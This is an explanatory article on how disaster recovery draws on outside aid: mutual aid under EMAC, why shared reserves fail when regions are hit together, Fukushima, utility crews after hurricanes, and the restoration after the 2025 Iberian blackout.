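# Outside aid in disaster recovery, and what happens when every region fails at once

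## How disaster recovery draws on places that were not hit

Places struck by a disaster seldom recover alone. After a hurricane, utility crews from several states away restring power lines, and warehouses outside the flood zone send bottled water and cots. Outside aid means the people, equipment, supplies and services that reach a stricken place from places the disaster missed. Much of it is what emergency managers call mutual aid, which is provided under agreements in which each party promises to help the others when it can.

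Mutual aid agreements depend on an assumption that is usually left unstated. *Weaponizing mutual aid* (Greer, 2021) states it explicitly: an incident will not affect all the partners "at the same time and to the same extent", so some will be free to help. Greer was writing about COVID-19, when this assumption failed. He takes it to hold for fires, floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, and it mostly does, because each hits a limited area and people outside that area can help. He treats only pandemics and biological attacks as able to strike many jurisdictions at once, but a solar storm or a faulty software update can do so too.

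### Who asks whom

Few places could manage without mutual aid. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) states in its *National Incident Management System (NIMS) Guideline for Mutual Aid* (2023), a working draft, that most jurisdictions do not keep enough people and equipment to handle extreme events independently. Cost explains much of this, since a county that kept enough boats and crews for the worst flood in a century would pay for them through decades when they sat idle. Greer describes mutual aid as a way for jurisdictions to get the most from what they own while holding down what they spend. Each partner can keep less than it would need in its own worst case and depend on the others for the rest.

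Greer pictures requests for aid as rings spreading outward from the disaster. If an incident commander needs a large generator and the local jurisdiction has none, the request passes to the region, then the state, then the federal government and finally other countries, until someone finds one. A jurisdiction should have committed all its own resources before it asks, but it need not have used them up. Someone also has to track the request, or two jurisdictions may both fill it. Tribal nations can skip this sequence and go straight to federal agencies because they are sovereign governments.

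The order is less strict at both ends than the picture suggests. Some local aid needs no request. Under what FEMA calls local automatic aid, a dispatcher sends the nearest fire engine, even if it is across the town boundary. In FEMA's training material, a state tries its own resources first, then other states, then the federal government. But under the *EMAC Operations Manual* (2023), written by the National Emergency Management Association (NEMA), the professional body of state emergency directors, a state can approach other states, FEMA or both.

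Federal aid became harder to count on in 2026. *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026) carried an Associated Press finding that President Trump was taking longer to approve disaster aid. *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026) reported that states were unsure what support to expect. In October, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told state officials to build up the money and capability to handle most disasters themselves, according to a Politico report quoted in *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026). Hamilton also announced plans for "national mutual aid", in which states would help one another recover. The administration had not formally announced any change by then. If the change goes ahead, recovery will depend more on other states, and so on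 some of them being unharmed.

### What the outside can send

Skilled people are the most visible kind of outside aid, and they need a lot of support to be useful. Under the NEMA manual, the lending state briefs its teams on transport, fuel, lodging, meals, communications, professional credentials and whether cash machines are working. The stricken area may be short of all of these. When a host promises support it cannot provide, the helpers are delayed, as firefighters sent to New Orleans in 2005 were while they looked for their own supplies.

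States that lend equipment usually send people with it. The National Governors Association's legal briefing *Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2019) advises lenders to consider who will accompany a machine, how it will be moved, where it can be kept securely, and who will inspect it for damage before and after the loan. Most states own mobile command vehicles, but Bea's overview for Congress, *The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC)* (2006), noted that relatively few had cargo aircraft or technical rescue teams to offer.

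Unlike crews and trucks, stocks of food, medicine or bedding often never return to the lender. Greer gives the example of borrowed cots, which often cost more to clean after a disease outbreak than to replace.

Spare production is the ability of a factory, laboratory or office elsewhere to take on extra work in an emergency, which planners call surge capacity. Sometimes the work can be sent to the place with spare capacity. EMAC's website gives the example of a laboratory hit by a disaster sending its newborn blood samples to a laboratory in another state, and it also mentions mapping that specialists do remotely. This kind of aid needs a courier or a data link, but no lodging for visiting workers.

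A working network nearby is a form of aid, though it is easy to overlook because it isn't shipped in. Engineers can restore power to a blacked-out town by reconnecting it to a neighbouring grid that is still live. This requires an intact line, operators on both sides who can talk to each other, and spare electricity on the neighbouring grid.

Money pays for the other kinds of aid and for the rebuilding afterwards, and it can be sent faster than any of them. But it can hire a repair crew only if one is free. If every crew is busy at home, more money mainly raises the price of hiring one.

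### How a request moves through EMAC

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, or EMAC, is the main legal channel through which American states lend one another staff and equipment. In response to Hurricane Andrew, which devastated the area around Miami in 1992, Southern governors drew up a regional compact the following year and opened it to every state in 1995. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to such agreements, which Congress did in *Public Law 104-321* (1996). EMAC's members are now the fifty states, the District of Columbia and four territories.

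A request starts with the governor of the stricken state, the only governor who must declare an emergency or disaster. According to EMAC's account, officials can open an event in the shared online system beforehand to warn that requests are likely, but the state cannot receive help until the declaration is in force.

The state's emergency agency then works out what it lacks. Under the compact, a request must state the function needed (such as fire service or medical care), the number and type of people and machines, an estimate of how long the state will need them, and a place, time and contact for their arrival. In *Emergency Management Assistance Compact* (2007), an audit for the Senate, the Government Accountability Office found that requests for "search and rescue" teams that did not specify whether the job called for aircraft or dogs had delayed deployments by three days or more.

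The agency asks the closest states first, measured by time or distance. This gets help there sooner, but those states are also the most likely to be in the same storm's path. Officials in each state that receives the request weigh their own risk, ask fire departments or hospitals whether they can spare anyone, and post an offer with estimated costs. Some providers have already written a "mission ready package", a standard description of a team that the state can offer without changes. EMAC says making an offer with one takes less than a minute.

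If the state that needs help accepts the offer, the two states complete a Resource Support Agreement. The state offering help signs the part that sets out the request and the offer, and the state receiving it signs the part that accepts the offer. The agreement binds both states once both have signed. Authorised officials can also agree orally and put the agreement in writing within thirty days. Under the NEMA manual, officials use that option when the internet is down, and staff enter the mission in the online system once the connection returns.

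The team now travels to the host state and checks in at the reception centre, if there is one. The team's regular leaders keep command, while the host's emergency authorities direct the work. Team members have the same powers as local responders, except that they cannot arrest anyone unless the host state specifically authorises it.

Much of the compact's value comes from settling legal questions before anyone sets out. If a nurse on the Ohio state payroll goes to Florida at Florida's request, she counts as licensed there for the emergency, within any limits Florida's governor sets. If a patient sues, the law treats her as Florida's agent, and neither she nor Ohio is liable for what she did in good faith, which excludes gross negligence, recklessness and wilful misconduct. If she breaks a leg on duty, Ohio compensates her as it would if she had been hurt working in Ohio, and it cannot claim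 the money back from Florida.

A nurse from a private hospital has these protections only if her own state has a way to treat her as one of its workers. Arizona and Maine have passed laws that allow this, according to the National Governors Association's briefing. Local officials also have to know the rules. In 2005, health officials in Mississippi made one visiting medical team fill in licence applications that the compact had rendered unnecessary.

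Payment comes last. The fire department that sent a crew documents its costs for its own state, which audits the claim and forwards it to the state that received the help. That state audits the claim again and must pay it even if federal money doesn't arrive. EMAC's guidance for finance officers recommends 45 days for each step and allows those who sent help to waive the bill.

Slow repayment can reduce future aid. After the 2004 Florida hurricanes, states that had sent aid waited ten months for full repayment. State and local officials told GAO that delays after the 2005 storms had made them reconsider how much aid to send in future. Some states now spare their local agencies the wait. Colorado repays them from a mobilisation fund, and Nevada in effect acts as their bank (NEMA, 2022).

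### Sending help is voluntary

This procedure does not compel a state to lend. Article IV of the compact begins with what looks like a duty, that each state take the action "necessary to provide and make available" its resources, but it then allows a state to withhold whatever it needs for its own "reasonable protection". Bea reads this as leaving states free to refuse. Greer reads it a little more strictly, and holds that a state should be able to point to a real need at home. The difference matters little in practice, because none of the compact's thirteen articles appoints anyone to check that need. States also cannot force individual responders to deploy.

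A state that fears trouble of its own has another reason not to send a crew. Greer writes that it cannot recall the crew until the borrowing state releases it. He worries that officials might make up an excuse for refusing to help, and that the state they turned down might later retaliate.

Under Article III of the compact, members are to identify the emergencies they "might jointly suffer", but it gives no rule for dividing scarce crews among several states that ask at once. In 2007, emergency managers from several states told GAO that they did not expect EMAC to work well in an influenza pandemic.

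### When failures coincide

How much help remains available depends on how often regions fail at the same time. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose two states each need outside help in one week out of fifty. If their needs were independent, both would need help in the same week about once in 2,500 weeks, or roughly once in 48 years. If both need help in the same week every five years, their failures are correlated, whatever the reason.

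Common-mode failure is a type of correlated failure in which several units, including the backups, fail from one shared cause. For example, two mains-powered alarm clocks on the same household circuit will not wake anyone after a power cut. Failures can also be correlated without a shared cause of this kind, as when one overloaded machine stops and its work overloads the next. A battery-powered clock solves the first problem, while the second requires more spare capacity in the remaining machines.

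An event's footprint is the set of places and sectors it disables. The more places the footprint covers, the fewer are left to lend help. For example, heavy snow that closes the schools in one town usually closes them in the next, so neither town can take in the other's pupils.

A disaster that disrupts several sectors can stop help from arriving even when the places sending it are unharmed, because crews need roads, fuel, telephones and a way to pay. On a small scale, a power cut in one building stops both the lift and the cordless phone a resident would use to call the repair company.

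Failures in different places, with unrelated causes, can also happen at the same time. A family with one spare car can lend it to a daughter in March and a son in June, but if both their cars break down in the same week, only one of them can borrow it.

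## Why shared reserves fail when disasters are correlated

A reserve that many regions share is cheap because they rarely need it at the same time. In an invented example, fifty regions each have a 2% chance of disaster in any year, and they share an outside reserve of crews and equipment that can serve four regions a year. On average, one region a year needs help (2% of fifty), so a reserve for four looks generous.

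### Fifty regions and one reserve

If each of the fifty regions has a 2% chance of a disaster each year, independently of the others, the number of stricken regions follows the binomial distribution. In 36% of years no region has a disaster, in 37% one does, in 19% two do, in 6% three do and in 1.5% four do. Four or fewer regions are therefore stricken in 99.7% of years, and the reserve falls short in only about one year in 310.

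Expected unmet need is the average number of regions per year that the reserve cannot help. The reserve can help four regions, so one goes without help if five are struck, two if six are struck, and so on. Multiplying each shortfall by its probability and adding the results gives about 0.004 regions a year.

Suppose each region's annual risk is still 2%, but half of it now comes from a shock that hits all fifty regions together, and the other half from separate local disasters. An average of one region a year is still stricken, and an insurer who looked at any single region would notice no difference. But in a year when the shock hits, which has a 1% chance of happening, fifty regions need help and the reserve can help only four, leaving 46 without aid. Expected unmet need is therefore about 0.46 regions a year (1% of 46), since local disasters add almost nothing. That is about 120 times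 as high as when all disasters were local.

Most of that increase comes from the size of the shortfalls. They happen about three times as often as before, roughly once a century, but the average shortfall grows from slightly more than one region to about 45. A manager who judged the reserve by how often it was large enough would see only a small drop, from 99.7% of years to 99.0%.

A bigger reserve helps much less when disasters are correlated than when they are independent. With independent disasters, doubling the reserve to cover eight regions cuts expected unmet need more than five thousandfold. With the shared shock, the same doubling cuts it only from 0.46 to 0.42. To bring unmet need back to 0.004, the regions would need a reserve large enough for all fifty, so sharing would no longer reduce the amount they have to hold.

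Half is a large share of the risk to put down to one shock, but a smaller share still does a lot of damage.

If the shock accounted for only a twentieth of each region's risk, it would be expected once in a thousand years. Expected unmet need would then be about 0.05 regions a year, still about 13 times as high as if disasters were independent.

### How many regions can fail before aid runs out

The reserve in this example is held outside all fifty regions. Under mutual aid, the regions that haven't been hit are the reserve, so each additional disaster adds a region that needs help and removes one that could provide it.

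Suppose a disaster hits a share f of N regions. Each unhit region can spare an amount s, and each stricken region needs an amount d from outside, measured in the same units. The unhit regions can offer (1 − f)Ns between them, and the stricken ones need fNd. Setting the two equal and solving for f gives the break-even share:

f = s / (s + d)

If an unhit region can spare a tenth of what a stricken region needs, then s = 0.1, d = 1 and the break-even share is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Among the fifty regions, there is enough aid for four disasters at once but not five.

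| Regions hit | Aid needed | Aid the others can spare | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.9 | all |
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | all |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 40% |
| 25 | 25 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | none |

Coverage drops quickly after that point, mainly because the same small surplus is shared among more stricken regions. The break-even share depends only on the ratio of s to d, so it rises from 9% to 17% if each region can spare twice as much or if each stricken region needs half as much. To cope with half the regions failing together, every region would have to keep as much to spare as a stricken region needs, and mutual aid is meant to avoid the expense of holding reserves that large.

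### Repairs that can wait

The break-even share is suited to needs that must be met immediately, such as intensive care beds. Broken power lines can be repaired later, although longer outages do harm, so a shortage of crews delays repairs.

Suppose that crews can move freely and every region sends all of its own. Each region has c crews, and each stricken region has W crew-days of repairs to do. The total work is fNW, the total workforce is Nc, and dividing one by the other gives the restoration time:

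T = f × W/c

W/c is the time a region would take to repair its damage with only its own crews. If a disaster hits 5% of regions and repairs take 7 days, W/c must be 140 days. If the same damage hit 20% of regions, repairs would take 28 days, and if it hit half of them, 70 days. If it hit every region, repairs would take the full 140 days because no region could spare crews for another. Each region would have the same damage and workforce as in the 5% case, but repairs would take twenty times as long without outside crews.

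The formula overstates the benefit of mutual aid because it assumes that twenty times the crews work twenty times as fast and that unhit regions will send all their crews. If they send only a tenth, repairs after the 5% disaster take about 48 days, while the 100% case still takes 140. Regions that lend cautiously therefore lose less aid in a simultaneous failure, but only because they give each other less help in ordinary disasters.

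### Why adding members stops helping

The usual remedy for a pool that is too small is to recruit more members, which works well when their risks are independent. If each member's loss has variance σ², a measure of how widely it swings from year to year, the average loss of N independent members has variance σ²/N. With a hundred members, the variance of the average loss is a hundredth of the variance of one member's loss.

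Correlation adds a term. The average of N losses contains N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of members. If every pair has the same correlation ρ (zero for no linear relation, one for losses that move in step), each covariance is ρσ². Dividing the total by N² gives:

Variance of the average = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term in the bracket shrinks as members join, but the first does not depend on N, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ², however large the pool.

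In the fifty-region example, the shared shock produces a correlation of about 0.495 between any two regions. An average of 2% of regions are hit each year with or without the shock, but the standard deviation of that share is 2.0 percentage points if the regions are independent and 9.9 with the shock. Adding more regions exposed to the same shock could not bring it below 9.8. By this measure, fifty correlated regions spread risk about as well as two independent ones. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, a pool of any size would spread risk no better than ten independent regions.

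Adding regions to a shared reserve helps if the disaster cannot reach them. One region outside the affected area is more useful than a hundred inside it, which cannot send help. Similarly, checking an AI model's answers against more models does not help catch mistakes that all of them make.

### Backups that share a weakness

Reliability engineers estimate how often common-mode failure will defeat the backups in a single installation. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which has become the de facto choice because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat.

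The model splits each component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component in the group, and the rest comes from causes that affect one at a time. Two backups can then fail together through one shared cause, with probability βQ, or through two separate faults that happen to coincide:

Joint failure ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Two backups that each fail 1% of the time would both fail 0.01% of the time if they were independent. If β = 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each backup's failures come from a shared cause, that cause makes both fail 0.1% of the time and coincidence adds about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the independent rate. Adding a third identical backup lowers it only to 0.10%, whereas three independent backups would all fail 0.0001% of the time. The fifty regions follow the same model with β at about one half.

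A β of 0.1 is convenient for illustration, but some real equipment has a lower β. In *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, Degonish (2026) used records of emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants and a more detailed model related to the beta-factor model. The records contained about 145 independent failures to start and one event in which both generators of a pair failed to start. After combining these records with wider data on shared failures, Degonish estimated the shared fraction for a pair at about 0.9%, or 0.6% to 1.5% under alternative assumptions about testing.

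Even a fraction this small matters for reliable machines. In every 100,000 demands, shared causes would stop both generators from starting about 1.9 times, compared with 0.5 times for coincidence alone. When generators start and then fail while running, shared causes would account for about eight times as many double failures as coincidence. For failures while taking up load, the two are roughly equal.

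A single case of two failures happening together is weak evidence for estimating how often they will coincide, and records of past failures don't include hazards that have never struck. For example, a generator that starts reliably in monthly tests may still be in a basement that floods.

### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling systems need electricity from another source. The plant had outside power lines, diesel generators in case the lines failed, and batteries in case the generators failed.

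According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), the earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima plant by bringing down a transmission tower and wrecking equipment in a substation. The diesel generators started within about a minute, as designed. The tsunami arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded generators, pumps, electrical panels and batteries. Five of the six reactor units lost alternating current within five minutes, and three of those soon lost battery power as well.

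Slides from Tokai University (2025) list twelve emergency diesel generators at Fukushima Daiichi, eleven of which stopped. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, eleven failures at once would be practically impossible. But the failures had a common cause, the water. "They were drowned," Pal Vincze of the International Atomic Energy Agency said in the agency's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*.

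The twelfth generator, at Unit 6, was air-cooled and stood above the flood. By five the next morning workers had connected it to Unit 5, and its power saved that unit. Units 1, 2 and 3 had no such help. Staff there scavenged batteries from vehicles to run instruments and critical systems, but the cores melted.

Aid from farther away had to travel through the area hit by the same disaster. Debris blocked roads on the site, and the earthquake and tsunami had overwhelmed emergency services across the region. An emergency centre about five kilometres away was never fully staffed because of damaged roads and traffic, and its only working telecommunications link was by satellite. The plant's owner, TEPCO, began sending reinforcements on the first day. Staff from other utilities began arriving under existing agreements on 13 March, two days after Unit 1 had lost essentially all its cooling.

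### Equipment centres for American reactors

After the Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of their installed safety systems. The industry's plan has three phases. A plant first relies on its installed equipment, then uses portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally receives equipment from elsewhere. The first two phases give outside aid time to arrive, which the Fukushima operators did not have.

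For the third phase, the industry opened two shared equipment centres in 2014, in Memphis and Phoenix. The Pooled Equipment Inventory Company, one of the scheme's operators, describes the design in its white paper *National SAFER Response Centers* (2014). Planners chose the two cities so that a single extreme event would not disable both centres. Either centre can get its first equipment to any US plant within 24 hours of a request, using trucks for distances up to about 720 miles and aircraft for longer ones. Most components weigh no more than about 8,000 pounds, so that a helicopter can lift them if floods or debris block the roads.

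Borrowed equipment also has to fit the site that receives it. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Fukushima Five Years Later* (2016) describes how the industry agreed on standard pump and cable connections and wrote a response playbook for each site. According to the utility Southern Company, trained staff travel with the equipment to help set it up and start it.

Each centre stocks enough standard equipment for four reactors. The planners chose that number by sorting nuclear sites into ten hazard regions and estimating the most reactors that one hurricane, tornado, earthquake or regional flood could disable. This method is more careful than planning for average demand, and engineers have used simulation for a similar purpose with spare power transformers. But at Fukushima Daiichi alone, five units lost alternating-current power, one more than a centre is equipped for. The estimate also depends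 on which hazards the planners included, and all of these are local or regional.

The helicopters are another weak point, because hospitals and rescue teams would want the same aircraft after a regional disaster. The centres rely on commercial operators whose aircraft could be anywhere in North America on a given day, and state and federal helicopters are further options. The white paper reports successful demonstrations by road and air, but in both cases the organisers had already placed a pump near the destination and simulated most of its journey. They timed the truck and aircraft loading separately.

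Splitting the cost among every company that operates a US reactor keeps each share modest, even on the higher of two published figures. The industry's announcement, *U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Developing Regional Response Centers to Deliver Emergency Equipment*, put the whole scheme at about $40 million to start and $4 million a year to run. World Nuclear News' *First base for US emergency response* gave those sums for Phoenix alone, with similar costs for Memphis.

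### Simulating the movement of supplies

The 2011 disaster also prompted research on how unaffected cities can best supply affected ones. *Resource Redistribution Method for Short-Term Recovery of Society after Large Scale Disasters* (Lubashevskiy, Kanno and Furuta, 2014) simulated the first hours of recovery to study how quickly food, water, medicine and fuel could reach survivors. The simulation used Fukushima prefecture as a guide to distances and population.

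In the basic simulation, twenty equal cities hold more supplies than they need, and a disaster strikes three neighbouring cities in one corner. At each step the algorithm finds the city with the most people lacking supplies and assigns it a truckload from whichever donor can deliver soonest. Each donor can load only a limited number of trucks at a time, so an idle distant city may deliver sooner than a busy nearby one.

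Sharing worked very well under these conditions. When the stricken cities needed four times as many truckloads, recovery took less than twice as long, because more cities helped. Tripling the number of trucks each city could load at once shortened recovery by less than 30%. Adding cities to the network helped a great deal as it grew from 20 to 80, but the gain levelled off at around 100. Beyond that, waiting for a nearby city to load another truck was quicker than calling on a remote one. Distance causes this limit, which would exist even if the cities' risks were independent.

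Where the supplies were stored also mattered. The researchers compared the equal cities with a network in which four large centres held all the surplus and sixteen smaller cities had none. When disaster struck a small city in this network, it recovered more slowly than a city in the equal network, although it needed 40% fewer truckloads. When disaster struck a centre, recovery took twice as long again, because the centre needed more and only three donors remained.

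In a further simulation, the disaster also destroyed communications. Nine of 81 cities were short of supplies, and no city could report its condition until equipment arrived from one of two distant corners. The first truckloads reached the nine cities between 2.5 and 3.8 hours late, depending on when each city regained contact. Overall recovery finished only about 2.5 hours late, because cities already in contact kept sending supplies while the network grew.

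These results hold only below the break-even share, because Lubashevskiy and colleagues' model requires total supplies after the disaster to exceed total need. At the heaviest damage in the three-city simulation, the break-even share is between 16% and 23%, depending on how one interprets the 60% surplus they give each city. The disaster hit 15%, just below that range. Their algorithm can show how fast a surplus reaches the people who need it, but it has no solution when there is no surplus.

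### What the simple models leave out

A widespread disaster can be easier to handle than the formulas imply if it hits regions at different times. Suppose one cause strikes all fifty regions, but in ten waves of five. With the crew-time figures above, each wave takes 14 days to repair. If the waves come at least 14 days apart, the same crews can move from one to the next, and no region waits 140 days. This works only if the regions hit early release their helpers promptly and the later ones are willing to send crews away while expecting to be hit themselves.

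The formulas treat s, the amount each region can spare, as fixed, but officials who expect the same trouble next week will keep more at home, as a voluntary compact allows. If fear halves what each unhit region lends, the break-even share falls from 9% to just under 5%, and the fifty regions can support two stricken neighbours instead of four. Borrowers can also raise d by asking for more than they need or keeping it longer than necessary.

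Transport failures have a similar effect. If only half the aid arrives, the stricken regions are no better off than if the lenders had sent half as much. The Japanese simulations cut some roads but always left a route to every city, and every truck arrived. The road damage around Fukushima Daiichi shows how optimistic these assumptions are.

The models also treat aid as interchangeable. Regions need electricians, diesel and hospital beds in particular proportions, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Each kind of aid has its own break-even share, and the scarcest kind may delay the rest. Damage also varies, and a region with damage too minor to count as stricken may need no outside help but still have nobody to lend.

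Planners also have to estimate the correlation, usually from short records. A shock that hits every region and has a 1% chance of occurring each year has about a 60% chance of not occurring in fifty years. Officials who reviewed fifty years without one would find only scattered local disasters, and could easily conclude that their regions' risks were independent.

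## Hurricanes and the 2025 Iberian blackout: recovery with outside help

When Hurricanes Katrina and Rita struck the Gulf coast in August and September 2005, most of the United States was free to help. GAO counted about 66,000 people sent to the Gulf states through EMAC, about 46,500 National Guard troops and 19,500 civilians. They came from 48 states, two territories and the District of Columbia. The storms damaged parts of at least four states, so at least two of those states must have sent people as well as received them.

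States had never used the compact on this scale. New York asked for 26 people after the attacks of September 2001, and about 2,500 went to Florida after its 2004 hurricanes. Before 2004, states mostly borrowed emergency managers to staff their operations centres. But in 2005, most of the people sent, including firefighters, medical teams and search-and-rescue crews, went into the damaged areas.

Helpers arrived quickly, and their numbers kept growing for weeks. A talk hosted by EIIP (2006), which ran an online forum for emergency managers, presented the compact's own review of the season. Advance teams, which help a state draft its requests, were in Louisiana and Mississippi before Katrina made landfall. Within 36 hours 6,335 people had deployed, about a tenth of the total after 80 days. The number of Guard troops in the region, including the stricken states' own, rose from about 7,500 on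 the day of landfall to 30,000 six days later and 50,000 by 9 September.

The speaker took these figures as proof that the compact was "both effective and scalable". GAO was less satisfied, because the compact had rules for receiving emergency managers in a state's operations centre but none for receiving first responders in a disaster area, and officials lost track of some missions. The states did not run short of helpers in 2005, but they had trouble directing them.

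Conditions made it easier for Mississippi than for Louisiana to borrow crews and equipment. Mississippi's military planners had begun asking for security troops, engineers and helicopters before the storm arrived, and Florida, which had recently had hurricanes of its own, sent experienced teams to the Mississippi coast. In Louisiana, floodwater covered most of New Orleans, the largest city that needed help, and visiting crews struggled to find food and shelter there. The flood, rather than how well each state handled its requests, therefore explains some of the difference. But preparation does help, and Florida has cut the time it needs to arrange medical transport for patients in the Florida Keys by planning with other states in advance.

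### Line crews after Hurricane Sandy

Electric utilities run their own mutual aid, separate from EMAC. A utility that expects more damage than its crews can repair asks its regional mutual assistance group for help. On a conference call, each member reports how many line workers it needs or can release, and the group divides the available crews among the utilities that need them. A utility still in the storm's possible path usually keeps its crews until the danger has passed.

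The borrower pays the lender's costs, without a profit, from the time the crews set out. It also has to feed them and house them in hotels or, if it can't find rooms, in temporary camps. The crews need safety briefings, materials and someone who knows the local network, which the borrower must also provide. A utility that receives several thousand visiting workers in a few days can run short of beds and supervisors before line workers.

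Hurricane Sandy came ashore in New Jersey on 29 October 2012 and cut power to more than eight million homes and businesses across the Northeast and beyond. The industry estimated that about 67,000 people from across the United States and Canada worked to restore it. The Air Force flew crews and their trucks from southern California to New York. Most customers had power again within about two weeks.

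Utilities had formed regional groups with their neighbours, whose crews could arrive by road within hours, but Sandy was wide enough to hit several adjoining groups at once. The usual lenders needed their own crews, so utilities competed for help from farther away. In 2013 the industry created a national process for such cases, in which representatives of the regional groups allocate crews from across the country, including those of utilities beyond the storm's reach.

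### Storms in quick succession

In 2017 three major hurricanes tested whether the same pool could serve one disaster after another. Harvey hit Texas on 25 August, Irma reached mainland Florida on 10 September and Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September. Irma cut power to almost two-thirds of Florida's customers, and about 60,000 workers from the United States and Canada helped restore it. Florida's largest utility finished in about ten days. The sixteen days between Harvey and Irma gave utilities time to release crews from Texas, as in the example of disasters that arrive in waves.

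Puerto Rico's recovery took far longer. Maria blacked out the whole island, and the last customers waited about eleven months for power. The island's bankrupt public utility relied on contractors at first and did not ask mainland utilities for mutual aid until the end of October, nearly six weeks after the storm. Crews then had to bring their trucks by sea and work in steep terrain on a grid that had been poorly maintained for years.

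Money, distance, the late request for help and the condition of the grid explain at least as much of Puerto Rico's delay as Harvey and Irma do. Those two hurricanes stretched federal staff and supplies, but most of Florida's visiting line workers had finished their work by late September. Puerto Rico recovered slowly even though regions that had not been hit were willing to help, so plentiful aid can still arrive too late.

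Outside aid was tested again in 2024, when Hurricanes Helene and Milton made landfall in Florida thirteen days apart. Helene also wrecked roads and power lines as far north as the mountains of North Carolina. The industry reported that about 50,000 workers responded to each storm. Many worked on both, so the country did not have 100,000 line workers to spare. Far fewer would have been available for a storm that struck at the height of Helene's repairs.

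Federal money has supported much of the aid between states. The 2005 deployments through EMAC cost the federal government hundreds of millions of dollars, according to GAO. The administration's 2026 plan to leave most disasters to the states could therefore reduce this aid even in years when many crews are available. A poor state might request fewer crews, and a state that could send them might doubt that it would be reimbursed.

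### How Spain and Portugal lost power

Hurricanes break equipment, so recovery depends on people to repair it. The blackout of 28 April 2025 left the power stations and lines of mainland Spain and Portugal largely intact, so the two countries had little need of visiting repair crews but did need electricity to restart the power system.

About 60 million people lost power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, according to *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up an expert panel to carry out the official investigation. Specialists from two operators that the blackout had not affected led the panel, which found no single cause (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). Voltage in Spain rose too high, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some of them had been helping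 to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected.

The collapse took less than half a minute. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a set of slides on the panel's findings, traces the loss of 2.5 gigawatts (GW) of Spanish generation in about twenty seconds. Automatic systems then cut off some customers to match demand to supply. This is the standard defence against a power shortage, but it could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. Spain and Portugal lost all their demand at the time, about 25.6 GW and 5.9 GW respectively.

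At 12:33:21 protective devices opened the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco, which could otherwise have carried the disturbance outward. This kept the neighbouring grids live. EIC's *Informe final apagada* (2026), a Catalan engineers' report, treats both those live grids and the hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power as essential to beginning the restoration.

A small area of France near the border also lost power for a few minutes, and Linnert and colleagues list a 1.3 GW French nuclear reactor that disconnected unexpectedly at 12:40. The French grid could absorb that loss and send power to Spain a few minutes later because it was part of a continental network.

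### How a grid restarts

Most power stations need electricity to start. It runs the pumps that move water and fuel, the fans and the control room, and it normally comes from the grid. After a total blackout, operators can begin restoring power in two ways, and on 28 April they used both.

Operators can restore power after a blackout by extending a neighbour's live grid across the border. They connect a line, bring the first substation to the right voltage, and connect a power station and some customers to it before moving on to the next substation. The neighbour's grid holds the frequency steady while they work, because reconnecting a town adds very little to the demand on the whole network.

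The other is a black start, which begins at a power station that needs no outside electricity. Hydroelectric plants suit this well because a battery or small diesel generator can supply enough power to open the gates and let water turn the turbines. The plant then energises a line and reconnects customers in small blocks. Each block slows the generators slightly until they adjust. A block that is too large can stop them, and operators then have to start again.

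A plant and the customers it supplies form an electrical island. To join two islands, operators match their voltage and frequency and close the connecting switch when their alternating currents are in step. The joined island is larger and steadier, so it can take on bigger blocks. Operators can join an island to a foreign grid the same way, and the foreign grid then steadies it.

### The restoration, hour by hour

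Most of the times below come from the preliminary chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) published eleven days after the blackout. The number of islands at 15:30 comes from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a trade summary of the panel's later factual report. The figures for Spanish demand come from Linnert and colleagues. All times are Spanish local time.

| Time | Event | Time since collapse |
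|---|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal black out | 0 |
| 12:44 | First line from France live, in the west | 11 minutes |
| 13:04 | Line from Morocco live | 31 minutes |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts | 1 hour |
| 13:35 | Eastern link from France live | 1 hour |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands running in Spain | 3 hours |
| 16:11 | First Portuguese black start succeeds | 3 hours 38 minutes |
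| 17:26 | Second Portuguese black start succeeds | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| 18:36 | First line from Spain to Portugal live | 6 hours |
| 21:35 | Larger southern line to Portugal live | 9 hours |
| About 23:00 | Spain meets 51% of demand | 10½ hours |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid complete | 11 hours 49 minutes |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid complete | 15½ hours |
| 07:00 | Spain meets 99.95% of demand | 18½ hours |

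Hernani, in the Basque Country, was the first Spanish substation to regain power. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), gives the time as 12:43, a minute earlier than in the chronology. By about 17:00 the company had announced that parts of ten regions had power. Four of the ten border France, and the line from Morocco comes ashore in a fifth, Andalusia. About an hour later the company added parts of Madrid, in the middle of the country.

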